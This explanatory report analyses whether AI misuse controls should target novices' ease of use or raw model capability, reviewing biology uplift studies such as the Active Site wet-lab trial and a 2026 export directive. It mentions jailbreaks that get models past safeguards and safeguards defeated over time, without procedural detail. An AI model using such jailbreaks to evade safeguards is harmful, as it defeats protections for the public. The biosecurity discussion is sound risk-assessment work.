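# Should AI safety controls target usability for novices rather than raw model capability?

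## What do capability, usability and uplift mean?

AI models can help people do work they have no training for. Someone who has never programmed, for example, can get a working program from a chatbot. The worry is that models may also help untrained people do harmful work, such as breaking into computer systems, making sexual images of real people without their consent, or developing biological weapons. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence.

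Developers and governments cannot restrict everything. Every control takes staff and money, and most also hinder legitimate users, a problem that Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. What they should restrict depends on whether the danger comes mainly from what a model can do at its best or from whatever makes it easy to use, such as a chat window, ready-made software that works through a task unaided, or a free download. A highly capable model that only specialists can operate may help a novice less than a weaker model with a good app.

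In 2026 a company and a government both had to make this choice, and the government made it in a hurry. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced in April that it would give a model with strong hacking abilities only to selected partners. In June a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Anthropic believed the directive had been prompted by a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. Riegler and colleagues point out that the jailbreak finding described a model, a prompt and a task together, but the directive restricted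 only the model. They consider such restrictions necessary but insufficient.

### One model, two ways in

As a harmless example, suppose a model can write working programs but is available only through a programming interface (API), so users have to write code to send it requests and read its replies. The provider later adds a chat window. The model can write the same programs as before, but people who couldn't write the code to reach it can now ask in plain English.

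Capability is the best work a skilled user can get out of a model. Usability is how little skill, time and money a person needs to get useful work out of it. The chat window made models much more usable without changing their capability.

Something close to this happened when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had already offered the model that ChatGPT grew out of through its API for about ten months. Its launch announcement mentioned "providing an accessible interface", and Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, notes that a million people signed up in the first five days. ChatGPT was also free to try, so the effect of the interface can't be isolated, but a sudden jump in the model's capability does not explain the rush.

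Usability comes in degrees. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a study of 89 models for maps and satellite data, grades each model by how much prior knowledge a user needs to complete a bare minimum task with it. At the lowest level, users have to train the model themselves. At the next level they can download a trained model, and higher still the provider runs it and users call it through an API. A plugin for ordinary mapping software lets analysts use the same model even if they would not know what to do with the raw files.

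Capability is hard to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Testers see only what a model produces with particular prompts, tools and numbers of attempts. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a strong model look weak. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, a claim about capability that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about one test set-up. A failed test therefore shows only that the testers could not get the result with the tools and methods they used.

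How people access a model also determines who can restrict it later. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can filter its answers, keep records of requests or close an account. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set by training, anyone can download, run and alter. Anderljung and Hazell observe that restrictions on users and uses may depend on hosting, because a person who has the weights can usually disable those restrictions. An open-weight model can still be hard to use, since a file of weights ranks near the bottom of the geospatial scale until somebody builds an app around it.

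### Uplift depends on the comparison

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study as comparing people who attempt a task using AI with a baseline, such as internet access without AI. A model may give accurate, detailed answers about a subject and still provide no uplift if people could have found the same information with a search engine.

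A highly capable model can also fail to provide uplift because people use it badly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. The novices with models did much better, but the models alone often beat them on the same tasks.

The choice of baseline can decide an argument about policy. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) calls for measuring "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technology already pose. Much of the dispute in June 2026 was about marginal risk. Anthropic replied to the directive that other public models could find the same software flaws without any jailbreak. A model can give large uplift over the internet and none over its competitors. Comparing a model with the internet measures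 how much AI as a whole has changed the danger. Comparing it with its competitors is more useful for deciding whether to restrict that particular model.

### Four conditions for misuse

Suppose a novice, a person without training in the field concerned, sets out to do harm with a model's help. Four conditions have to hold:

- The model has the capability (probability *c*).
- The service gives it to this user, whatever safeguards and access rules are in place (*s*).
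- The user gets it out of the model, by asking for the right things and recognising a good answer (*e*).
- The user carries it out, with whatever manual skill, materials, accounts or money the job takes (*x*).

Each probability assumes that the conditions above it already hold, so the chance of success is their product:

P(success) = *c* × *s* × *e* × *x*

Engineers have long reasoned this way about rare accidents. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use a method from nuclear power and aerospace. They multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. The four-factor chain assumes the user wants to do harm, and separates what the service allows from the user's skill at asking for help and skill at carrying out the task.

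Some invented numbers show how the chain behaves. Let *c* be 0.9, *s* 0.5, *e* 0.4 and *x* 0.05. Then

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.009,

or a little under one chance in a hundred. A better interface that doubles *e* to 0.8 doubles the result to 0.018. A change in training that halves *c* to 0.45 halves the result to 0.0045. But halving *s*, *e* or *x* would do exactly the same, so the arithmetic by itself gives no reason to prefer one target to another. The question becomes which factor somebody can push down furthest and then keep down.

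Keeping *s* low may be harder than lowering it. Suppose a filter cuts *s* from 0.5 to 0.01, which reduces the chance of success from 0.009 to 0.00018. If a comparable model is then released with open weights, *s* for that model is close to 1, and the chance rises to about 0.018, twice what it was before the filter.

The small factors also have the most room to grow. In the example, *c* can rise only from 0.9 to 1, which adds about a ninth to the result, while *x* could in principle rise twentyfold. There is reason to expect *x* to start low in laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that the usual written tests of a model's biology do not capture hands-on skill. Those tests also do not show whether a novice can get expert help from the model. Some hands-on skill is physical, such as handling a pipette,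 and a chatbot can do little about it. Other parts are techniques that people could explain but seldom write down, and a chatbot might help with those.

Of the four terms, all but *c* depend on the user, and *s* is rarely a plain yes or no even for one person. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats a safeguard as something that takes time to defeat. A developer estimates the risk from novices without the AI assistant, then with it, then with its safeguards in place. The estimate assumes that people differ in how long they will keep trying, so a safeguard that a determined person could defeat in a month still stops everyone who gives up after a weekend.

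The formula has three limits. First, its factors are not independent. A stronger model tends to interpret clumsy questions better and give better advice when something goes wrong, so raising *c* may also raise *e* and *x*. Second, the product ignores the baseline. If the novice had a 0.008 chance with a search engine alone, the model has added almost nothing, and removing it would leave that chance unchanged. Third, real values for the four factors are scarce. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, each covering orders of magnitude, because no data would support precise figures.

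Risk depends on more than the chance that an attempt succeeds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also includes the number of people who try, how often they try and the damage that each success does. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), distinguishes three kinds of uplift for attackers: a better chance that an attack works, more attacks, and more valuable or better defended victims. Murray and colleagues also criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds by what models can do, without measuring the risk itself. In terms of the chain, those companies assess *c* and leave the rest to judgement.

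### Agents blur the line

So far the model has supplied the knowledge, and the user has done the asking and the work. Agents take over some of both. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes scaffolds as structures around a model that let it use tools or break a task into parts. An agent is a model in such a scaffold that carries out many steps by itself. It tries something, reads the error message and tries again, doing elicitation that the user would otherwise have to do. When the task consists of writing and running software, the agent also carries out much of the work. If an agent doubled both *e* and *x* in the invented example, the chance of success would rise from 0.009 to 0.036, with the same model and the same *c*.

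A small case from biology shows the effect, and also how ambiguous the word "novice" can be. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that one of them, who had no background in biology, used a coding agent to do specialist work on a biological AI model in a single weekend. But this person had worked as an AI engineer, and they concede that people with neither kind of training may not yet be able to do the same.

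Riegler and colleagues argue that offensive capability belongs to the model, the scaffold and the test procedure together, which seems right as a point about measurement. For choosing controls, it helps to decide whether an agent adds capability or usability by asking what an expert could already do. If a skilled team could have built the scaffold and got the same result, a company that packages it for everyone has raised usability but not capability. If the new scaffold produces a result that nobody could get from the model before, capability has risen too. In practice, the two kinds of change often happen within months of each other, and testers may struggle to tell them apart.

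### Raising the floor and raising the ceiling

An older distinction sorts the danger by who benefits. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) separated large language models, which learn from text, from biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents. Sandbrink argued that language models mainly lower barriers by putting existing knowledge within reach of more people, while design tools let sophisticated groups do things that nobody could do before. Writers on biosecurity now call these effects "raising the floor" and "raising the ceiling".

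Sandbrink compared four cases in a two-by-two grid. Without language models or design tools, only a few actors can cause large-scale harm. Language models alone make existing abilities available to more people, while design tools alone increase the maximum harm those few actors can cause. With both, more people can cause that greater harm. Sandbrink described most of this as speculative at the time.

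A higher floor can help trained scientists as well as amateurs. Sandbrink's example is the lead scientist of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons. The scientist, a virologist with a doctorate, reportedly did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces.

In the chain, raising the floor means higher *e* and *x* for people with little skill. Raising the ceiling means that *c* is no longer near zero for some task that no one could do before, and that success at that task does more damage. A control can work well against one and do nothing about the other.

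The distinction between floor and ceiling now works better for classifying users than for classifying tools. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that general-purpose agents may now raise both. They can choose and run biological tools for people who lack the expertise, and they can help sophisticated actors combine those tools and improve on their designs. Knowing the type of model is therefore no longer enough to tell whether it raises the floor or the ceiling.

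### Two answers

"Capability" can mislead because Anderljung and Hazell use it for what the wrongdoer can do. In their usage, an identity check on users counts as a restriction on capabilities. When the word refers to the model, the same check leaves capability unchanged and lowers *s*. Anthropic's April 2026 decision likewise left all the model's abilities intact and lowered *s* to nearly zero for everyone outside the chosen group.

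Restricting capability means lowering *c*. Developers leave dangerous material out of training or remove the ability through further training, and they or their governments hold back any model that still exceeds a set threshold. The control applies to the model itself, regardless of who might use it or through what interface.

Restricting usability means accepting that *c* may be high and reducing *s*, *e* and *x* for people without training. This is done through filters, identity checks, limits on ready-made agents, and checks at the places where a model's output would do damage. Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards this approach when they argue that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model.

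## Do AI models help novices do laboratory work?

In early 2025, language models began to beat biologists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices also do much better with a model than without one when the whole task takes place on a computer. Laboratory work is harder for models to help with because somebody has to do it by hand.

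In the largest trial so far, models from mid-2025 seem to have helped novices get somewhat further through laboratory tasks, but did not help more of them finish the whole sequence. Why they didn't finish matters for the choice of controls. If the models gave bad advice, newer models may already have solved the problem. If novices used good models badly, a better interface could solve it. If novices lacked the manual skill, neither would help much.

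### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues ran the trial in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research nonprofit. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques and gave everyone a four-hour course in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked on their devices.

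The trial ran the models without safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests and answers. It therefore measured what the models could do for novices without that screening, and did not test the classifiers themselves.

The participants were novices in a fairly loose sense. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. People with no scientific education would probably have done worse, with or without a model.

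Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method, work out the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask another person for help. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

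The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. Together they model the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three as their main measure. The other two tasks were pipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid), which was a warm-up, and measuring RNA, which was an extra.

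Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, the model group would still do at least this well by chance about three times in four.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
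| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Model users also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, with a P value of 0.025.

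One result out of four, near the cut-off for statistical significance, is weak evidence. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and so gives a lower P value than a two-sided test would when the difference runs the expected way. They also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, because they considered each task to measure a distinct skill.

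### What nine completions can show

Only nine people in the whole trial finished the core tasks. If two more model users had finished them, the model group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8%.

The team chose the trial's size assuming that 18.8% of participants would finish with the internet alone and 40.4% with models, much higher than the actual rates. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, expected 12% with the internet alone and 27% with models. The tasks were far harder than any of them expected, so the trial lost most of its power to detect a difference.

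Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards how much statistical power the trial had left. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising completion from 6.6% to roughly 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models had tripled the odds, raising completion to about 17%, the trial would still have missed the effect about one time in four.

The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but models could still have an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

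The trial is much more informative about how many novices could finish at all than about how much the model changed their chances, which is still an open question. A standard 95% interval for four successes among 77 participants is about 2% to 13%, well below the 27% that the forecasters expected. It is fairly safe to say that most novices using mid-2025 models could not complete the sequence in the trial's eight weeks.

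The main result also depended on whether the same people succeeded at both hard tasks. In the model group, 16% succeeded at cloning and 18% at virus production, but only 5% did both. In the internet group, fewer people produced the virus, but a larger share of those who did had also succeeded at cloning. The numbers are so small that this difference in overlap may well be due to chance.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from a loose assumption about the effect and updates it with the results. The model also accounted for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that novices are about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with an AI model as without one (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of a positive effect is 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries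 less weight than the one they registered in advance.

They also broke the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps. The model group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. For each task, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. The lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that starts well stays ahead for a while without further help.

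These results make a modest benefit more likely than none. Part of it was that more of the model users started the tasks. People who get further in eight weeks might finish if they had sixteen, or they might get stuck for good at the last step, as many did in cloning.

### Two smaller sources of laboratory evidence

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory points in the same direction but is far too small to be conclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a common three-day task, getting bacteria to make a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

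On the first attempt, three of the five model users completed all three days, compared with one of the five other participants. After a second attempt, four model users and three of the others had done so. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein in three samples from the model group and two from the other group.

Chance could easily produce a gap as large as the one on the first attempt. If the model made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would put at least three of those four in the model group about a quarter of the time.

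When participants got stuck, experts helped them, sometimes by working with them on a better prompt. That was sensible in a pilot meant to find out how to run such studies, but it makes the groups harder to compare, and novices working alone would not have this help. Romero-Severson and colleagues also concluded that the task was too easy to show a difference between the groups, since most people without the model could do it too.

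The UK AI Security Institute makes a stronger claim. It reports that novices in its unpublished studies managed difficult laboratory work with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. It gives no success rates and describes no comparison group. Some of the Active Site novices also succeeded at hard tasks, including a few who had no model, so the institute's report is compatible with the model helping a lot, a little or not at all.

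The link between heavier use and success is also hard to interpret, because keen participants may both ask more questions and work more carefully at the bench. At Active Site, where the team measured how much text each person exchanged with the models, heavier users did no better at cell culture. But people in trouble may ask more, which could hide a benefit from using the models.

### The model, its use and the hands

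According to the logs from the Active Site trial, participants got workable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models. In cloning, which also required analysing DNA sequences on a computer, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Model users made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the right ones at about the same rate.

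Even so, poor manual skill at first looked like the main obstacle in cloning. By the original count, 60 people in the model group requested materials and 56 of them asked for the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. So 44 people seemed to have known what to do and failed to do it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a different count. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research institute RAND reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They found that many of the 56 had requested several options, including the right ones, but had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination, and four more had the right combination but the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked.

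So the 77 people in the model group divide up as follows:

- 17 never requested materials.
- 31 worked from a plan that could not succeed.
- 17 had a workable plan but did not get the product.
- 12 succeeded.

By this count, bad decisions at the computer stopped nearly twice as many people as bench work. The success rate was 41% among those with a workable plan and 21% among all 56 participants. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper figure because nobody can know whether the 31 people stopped at the computer would also have failed at the bench. Those people may also have been clumsier or less careful.

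It is harder to say how much of the bad planning was the model's fault. The model produced the wrong sequences, which is a failure of *c* in the chain of four conditions. But an expert might have noticed the errors or asked a better question, and a novice often could not, which is a failure of *e*. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much less well than 2026 models do. A vague question can therefore fail with one model and succeed with a newer one, even if the user has learned nothing.

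Other failures had more to do with how participants used the models. Some barely used them, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Two in five never uploaded an image, though the course had covered the models' ability to read them. More use might not have helped, since neither heavier use nor uploading more images was associated with success at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suspect that using the models effectively takes more prompting skill than four hours of training can give.

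The remaining difficulty is manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Model users may have split their votes among several models, so this doesn't prove that they found YouTube more useful than AI as a whole. Still, they kept going back to videos even though they had access to some of the best models in the world. Between the second week and the eighth, their belief that the models were helping them also fell, while the internet group's belief that models would have helped rose.

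Participants in the trial avoided some difficulties that a real novice would face. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and never asked participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. In other ways the trial was stricter than real life, since participants could not study at home and had only eight weeks to learn.

### Can images and video teach tacit knowledge?

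Tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is skill that is hard to write down. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a safety specialist uses the term for what they picked up "here and there" over nearly thirty years at work. In a laboratory, tacit knowledge includes the feel of a delicate movement and the ability to see that something looks wrong. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* calls these muscle memory and sense memory and argues that people learn them from mentors. Tacit knowledge also includes small decisions and fixes, which *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) notes are never reported in a paper's methods section.

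Cell culture depends on keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, so it was a good test of whether such skills have to be learned from a mentor. Of the novices with only the internet, 55% managed it without one. Hong and colleagues take this as a challenge to the assumption that the task would be hard because it requires skills only a mentor can teach. If that assumption were true, language models would be a limited threat however much biology they knew.

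Video is one likely explanation. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded the tacit-knowledge barrier to biological weapons, and the popularity of YouTube in the trial fits that view. Video also raises the baseline, because a chatbot adds little by describing how to hold the equipment if a free video already shows it.

Unlike a recorded video, a model could in principle look at the user's own work and point out the mistake. UK AISI has tested this with photographs and questions like those a novice might send from the bench, such as questions about contamination or an odd instrument reading. Human experts scored between 42% and 64% on the three sets of questions. Until mid-2025, models gave far worse advice than a doctoral student from a relevant laboratory would, but then a model beat the experts for the first time.

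Those results came at about the time of the Active Site trial, so models that could read laboratory images well were appearing while many of the trial's participants sent models no images. But the AISI test supplied a suitable photograph and a clear question each time, whereas a novice has to realise that something is wrong, photograph the right thing and act on the answer.

Live video and voice were less successful in the early stages of the Los Alamos study. Volunteers found the interruptions distracting, disliked the voice, struggled to position the camera and mostly used text instead, although Romero-Severson and colleagues had expected untrained people to prefer spoken and visual guidance. The model's output also repeatedly included instructions to press a red button that the machines did not have. The team switched to o1, which worked in text, and this seemed to fix the problem, but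 users then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

That was an early product, and the team still expects video and voice to be essential to any AI laboratory assistant for people with little skill. But their experience shows that a richer interface isn't always easier to use. They add that even a change in the interface could increase or reduce uplift. A safety test that covers only the model could miss that effect.

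Because problems often arose in the interaction between the user, the model and the equipment, a developer could have models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory machines. This would target usability directly. But many students and technicians need that help, and anyone refused could look for the manual or a video, so the harm to legitimate users might well outweigh the benefit.

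Images and video can probably convey the tacit knowledge needed to recognise things, such as contamination. There is much less reason to think they can replace practice for skills that consist of physical movements.

### Does the result hold for 2026 models?

Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of novices using 2026 models at the bench. OpenAI has described two laboratory tests that are evidence about *c*, but neither put a novice at a bench. In December 2025 it reported that GPT-5 had proposed changes that made a cloning method 79 times as efficient, but human scientists still had to set up and run the experiments. The system card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's document on the model's abilities and risks, includes an exercise in which the model carries out as much of a laboratory workflow as it can by itself. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that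 the laboratory is simulated.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that derailed participants in 2025, which is the best clue to what a repeat of the study would find. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had worked from a correct plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the people who chose badly were as skilled at lab work as the rest.

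Even with perfect advice on cloning, however, most of the model group would not have completed all three core tasks. Only 18% of them produced the virus, so no more than 18% could have completed all three unless they also got better at that task. Newer models might help with virus production too, and people who spent less time on failed cloning would have had more time for it. The 2025 result probably understates what novices can now do in the computer-based parts of the work, but it is still the best evidence available for the parts they do by hand.

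Newer models also have weaknesses in laboratory judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

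A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge. A scientist can supply that hint, but a novice usually can't, and so would be unable to use some of the model's knowledge.

Professional scientists seem to have hit a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review also from September 2026, still lists tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for people without training, and describes the evidence that AI helps with laboratory tasks as mixed.

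A novice could also have somebody else do the bench work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes a case that neither trial covers, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and sends it to trained staff or to a cloud laboratory, where machines carry out experiments to order. This would largely remove the barrier that Hong and colleagues measured. *x* would then depend on what the laboratory agrees to do, and the laboratory could check the order and the customer.

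A new trial could substantially change estimates of the danger, though perhaps less than its headline result would suggest. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and some people think novices are the wrong group to worry about.

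Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, argues in the post for METR that researchers should run such trials about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. Righetti thinks that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, and that adding another model to an existing trial costs little.

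The proposal allows companies to release models between trials and correct their safeguards afterwards. Righetti accepts that this makes sense only if a release can be reversed to some degree, which rules out open-weight models.

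## Do novices get out of a model what it can do alone?

At Active Site it was hard to separate failures at the bench from failures at the computer. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving novices tasks done entirely on a computer. Even on these tasks, models working alone often beat the novices who used them.

Novices therefore seem to use only part of a model's capability. If so, a better interface could raise uplift without any change to the model.

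### Eight sets of biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They recruited two groups. Ten people, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions over two months. They switched between using models and using only the internet from task to task, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did coding tasks. Most did a single task, either with models or without.

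The written questions covered subjects such as troubleshooting virology experiments and interpreting DNA sequences. One of the coding tasks involved simulated laboratory robots. Participants had 90 minutes for most written questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with access to models could switch between several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

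Novices with models outscored novices without them on seven of the eight sets. They got 28% of the virology troubleshooting questions right, compared with 5% for the internet group, and 41% of the questions about human pathogens, compared with 10%.

The exception was a long virology task, on which the internet group scored 58% and the model group 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key research paper at the start, so the internet group already had something a model would otherwise have helped people find, and the uplift disappeared.

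Four of the sets also had scores from experts, who worked without AI. Novices with models outscored the experts on three of them, including virology troubleshooting (28% to 22%) and human pathogens (41% to 31%), but scored lower on molecular biology (25% to 33%). However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices could take up to 90 minutes on these sets. Experts with 90 minutes, or with models of their own, might have done much better.

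### Odds are not success rates

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate overall as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But they also report accuracy of about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which is only about three and a half times as high. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since they describe its confidence interval as one for an odds ratio.

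The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. A 20% chance of success means odds of 0.25, or one success for every four failures, and a 50% chance means odds of 1. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. It is close to the ratio of the success rates when success is rare, but can be much larger when success is common.

UK AISI has a similar figure for written laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Non-experts who used frontier models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A protocol counted as infeasible if it scored below five on a ten-point scale, which meant it lacked at least one essential component.

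Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as making success "almost five times more likely". That would be roughly right only if very few people in the internet group had succeeded, and AISI does not give the success rates. An odds ratio of 4.7 is compatible with all of these:

| Success with the internet | Success with models | Times as likely | Extra successes per 100 people |
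|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 | 15 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 | 34 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 32 |

The last column matters most for judging danger, because the same odds ratio could mean that models let three or four more people in every hundred write a feasible protocol, or that they let a third of all novices do so.

Using a model can greatly improve novices' performance. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 medical students, found that students with a model made the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The adjusted odds ratio was 7.0, although the success rate was only 2.4 times as high.

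AISI's result is still good evidence of uplift, because even the low end of the interval is well above 1. But it concerns written plans. AISI tested only a selection of protocols in a real laboratory, to check its scoring, and the Active Site trial showed that many people with a workable plan can still fail in the lab.

### Where the capability gets lost

On four of the written sets, Zhang and colleagues' scores for novices using models can be set beside scores for models working alone:

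| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42% | 61% |
| Human pathogens | 41% | 41% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28% | 11% |

In molecular biology, novices using a model scored about half what a model scored alone. For a model's right answer to reach the answer sheet, the user has to give the model all the relevant information, and the model has to answer as well in a long conversation as it does when given the question directly. The user then has to recognise the right answer, possibly among several wrong ones, and keep it.

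Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had the full question in front of them and could paste it into a model, so they should have lost little accuracy at that step. Anyone who pasted every question into the best model and copied its reply would have scored about as well as that model. So the novices who scored lower must have asked for something else, used a weaker model or overruled a correct answer.

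Some evidence suggests that novices overruled correct answers from the models. Most participants (83%) tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. People who know no biology may check an AI's work badly, even though checking is usually good advice. When novices using models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. The link between deference and higher scores could also come from hard questions, which may lead people both to doubt the model and to answer incorrectly.

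If novices had done as well in molecular biology as the models do alone, their score would have risen from 25% to 49% with the same models. An interface might recover some of that difference, for example by asking several models the question and showing the user the answer most of them gave. But this kind of help could at most bring novices up to roughly what the models can do. Raising scores much beyond that would take a better model or a user who can improve on the models' answers.

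### How far to trust the gap

In some ways, the models were tested under harder conditions than the novices. On the written questions, the models answered a plain prompt with no worked examples, while the novices could consult several models, search the internet and take their time. This makes it more striking that the models often did better than the novices.

The gap is also harder to interpret because the model-alone scores in molecular biology and on LAB-Bench appear to come from the best model, and novices had no way of knowing which model that was. Part of the loss may therefore come from using the wrong model rather than from using the right one badly. An interface could fix that too, by choosing the model for the user, but it is a different problem from poor prompting.

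The answer formats also differed. Many questions listed four to ten statements and asked for all the correct ones. A random guess gets all four statements right once in 16 attempts, and all ten about once in a thousand, so scores are low and a small change can look like a large multiple. The models answered the written sets in this select-all format, but the paper lists LAB-Bench as single-choice. If novices had to pick only one answer there, their task was easier, and the true gap is wider than 42% against 61%.

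Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest case of novices with models beating models alone, but it is weak evidence. It had 18 questions with one participant for each. A few participants also found some of the questions posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that set early. They suggest that human involvement helps more on open-ended questions, which may be true, but easier access to the answers would produce the same pattern.

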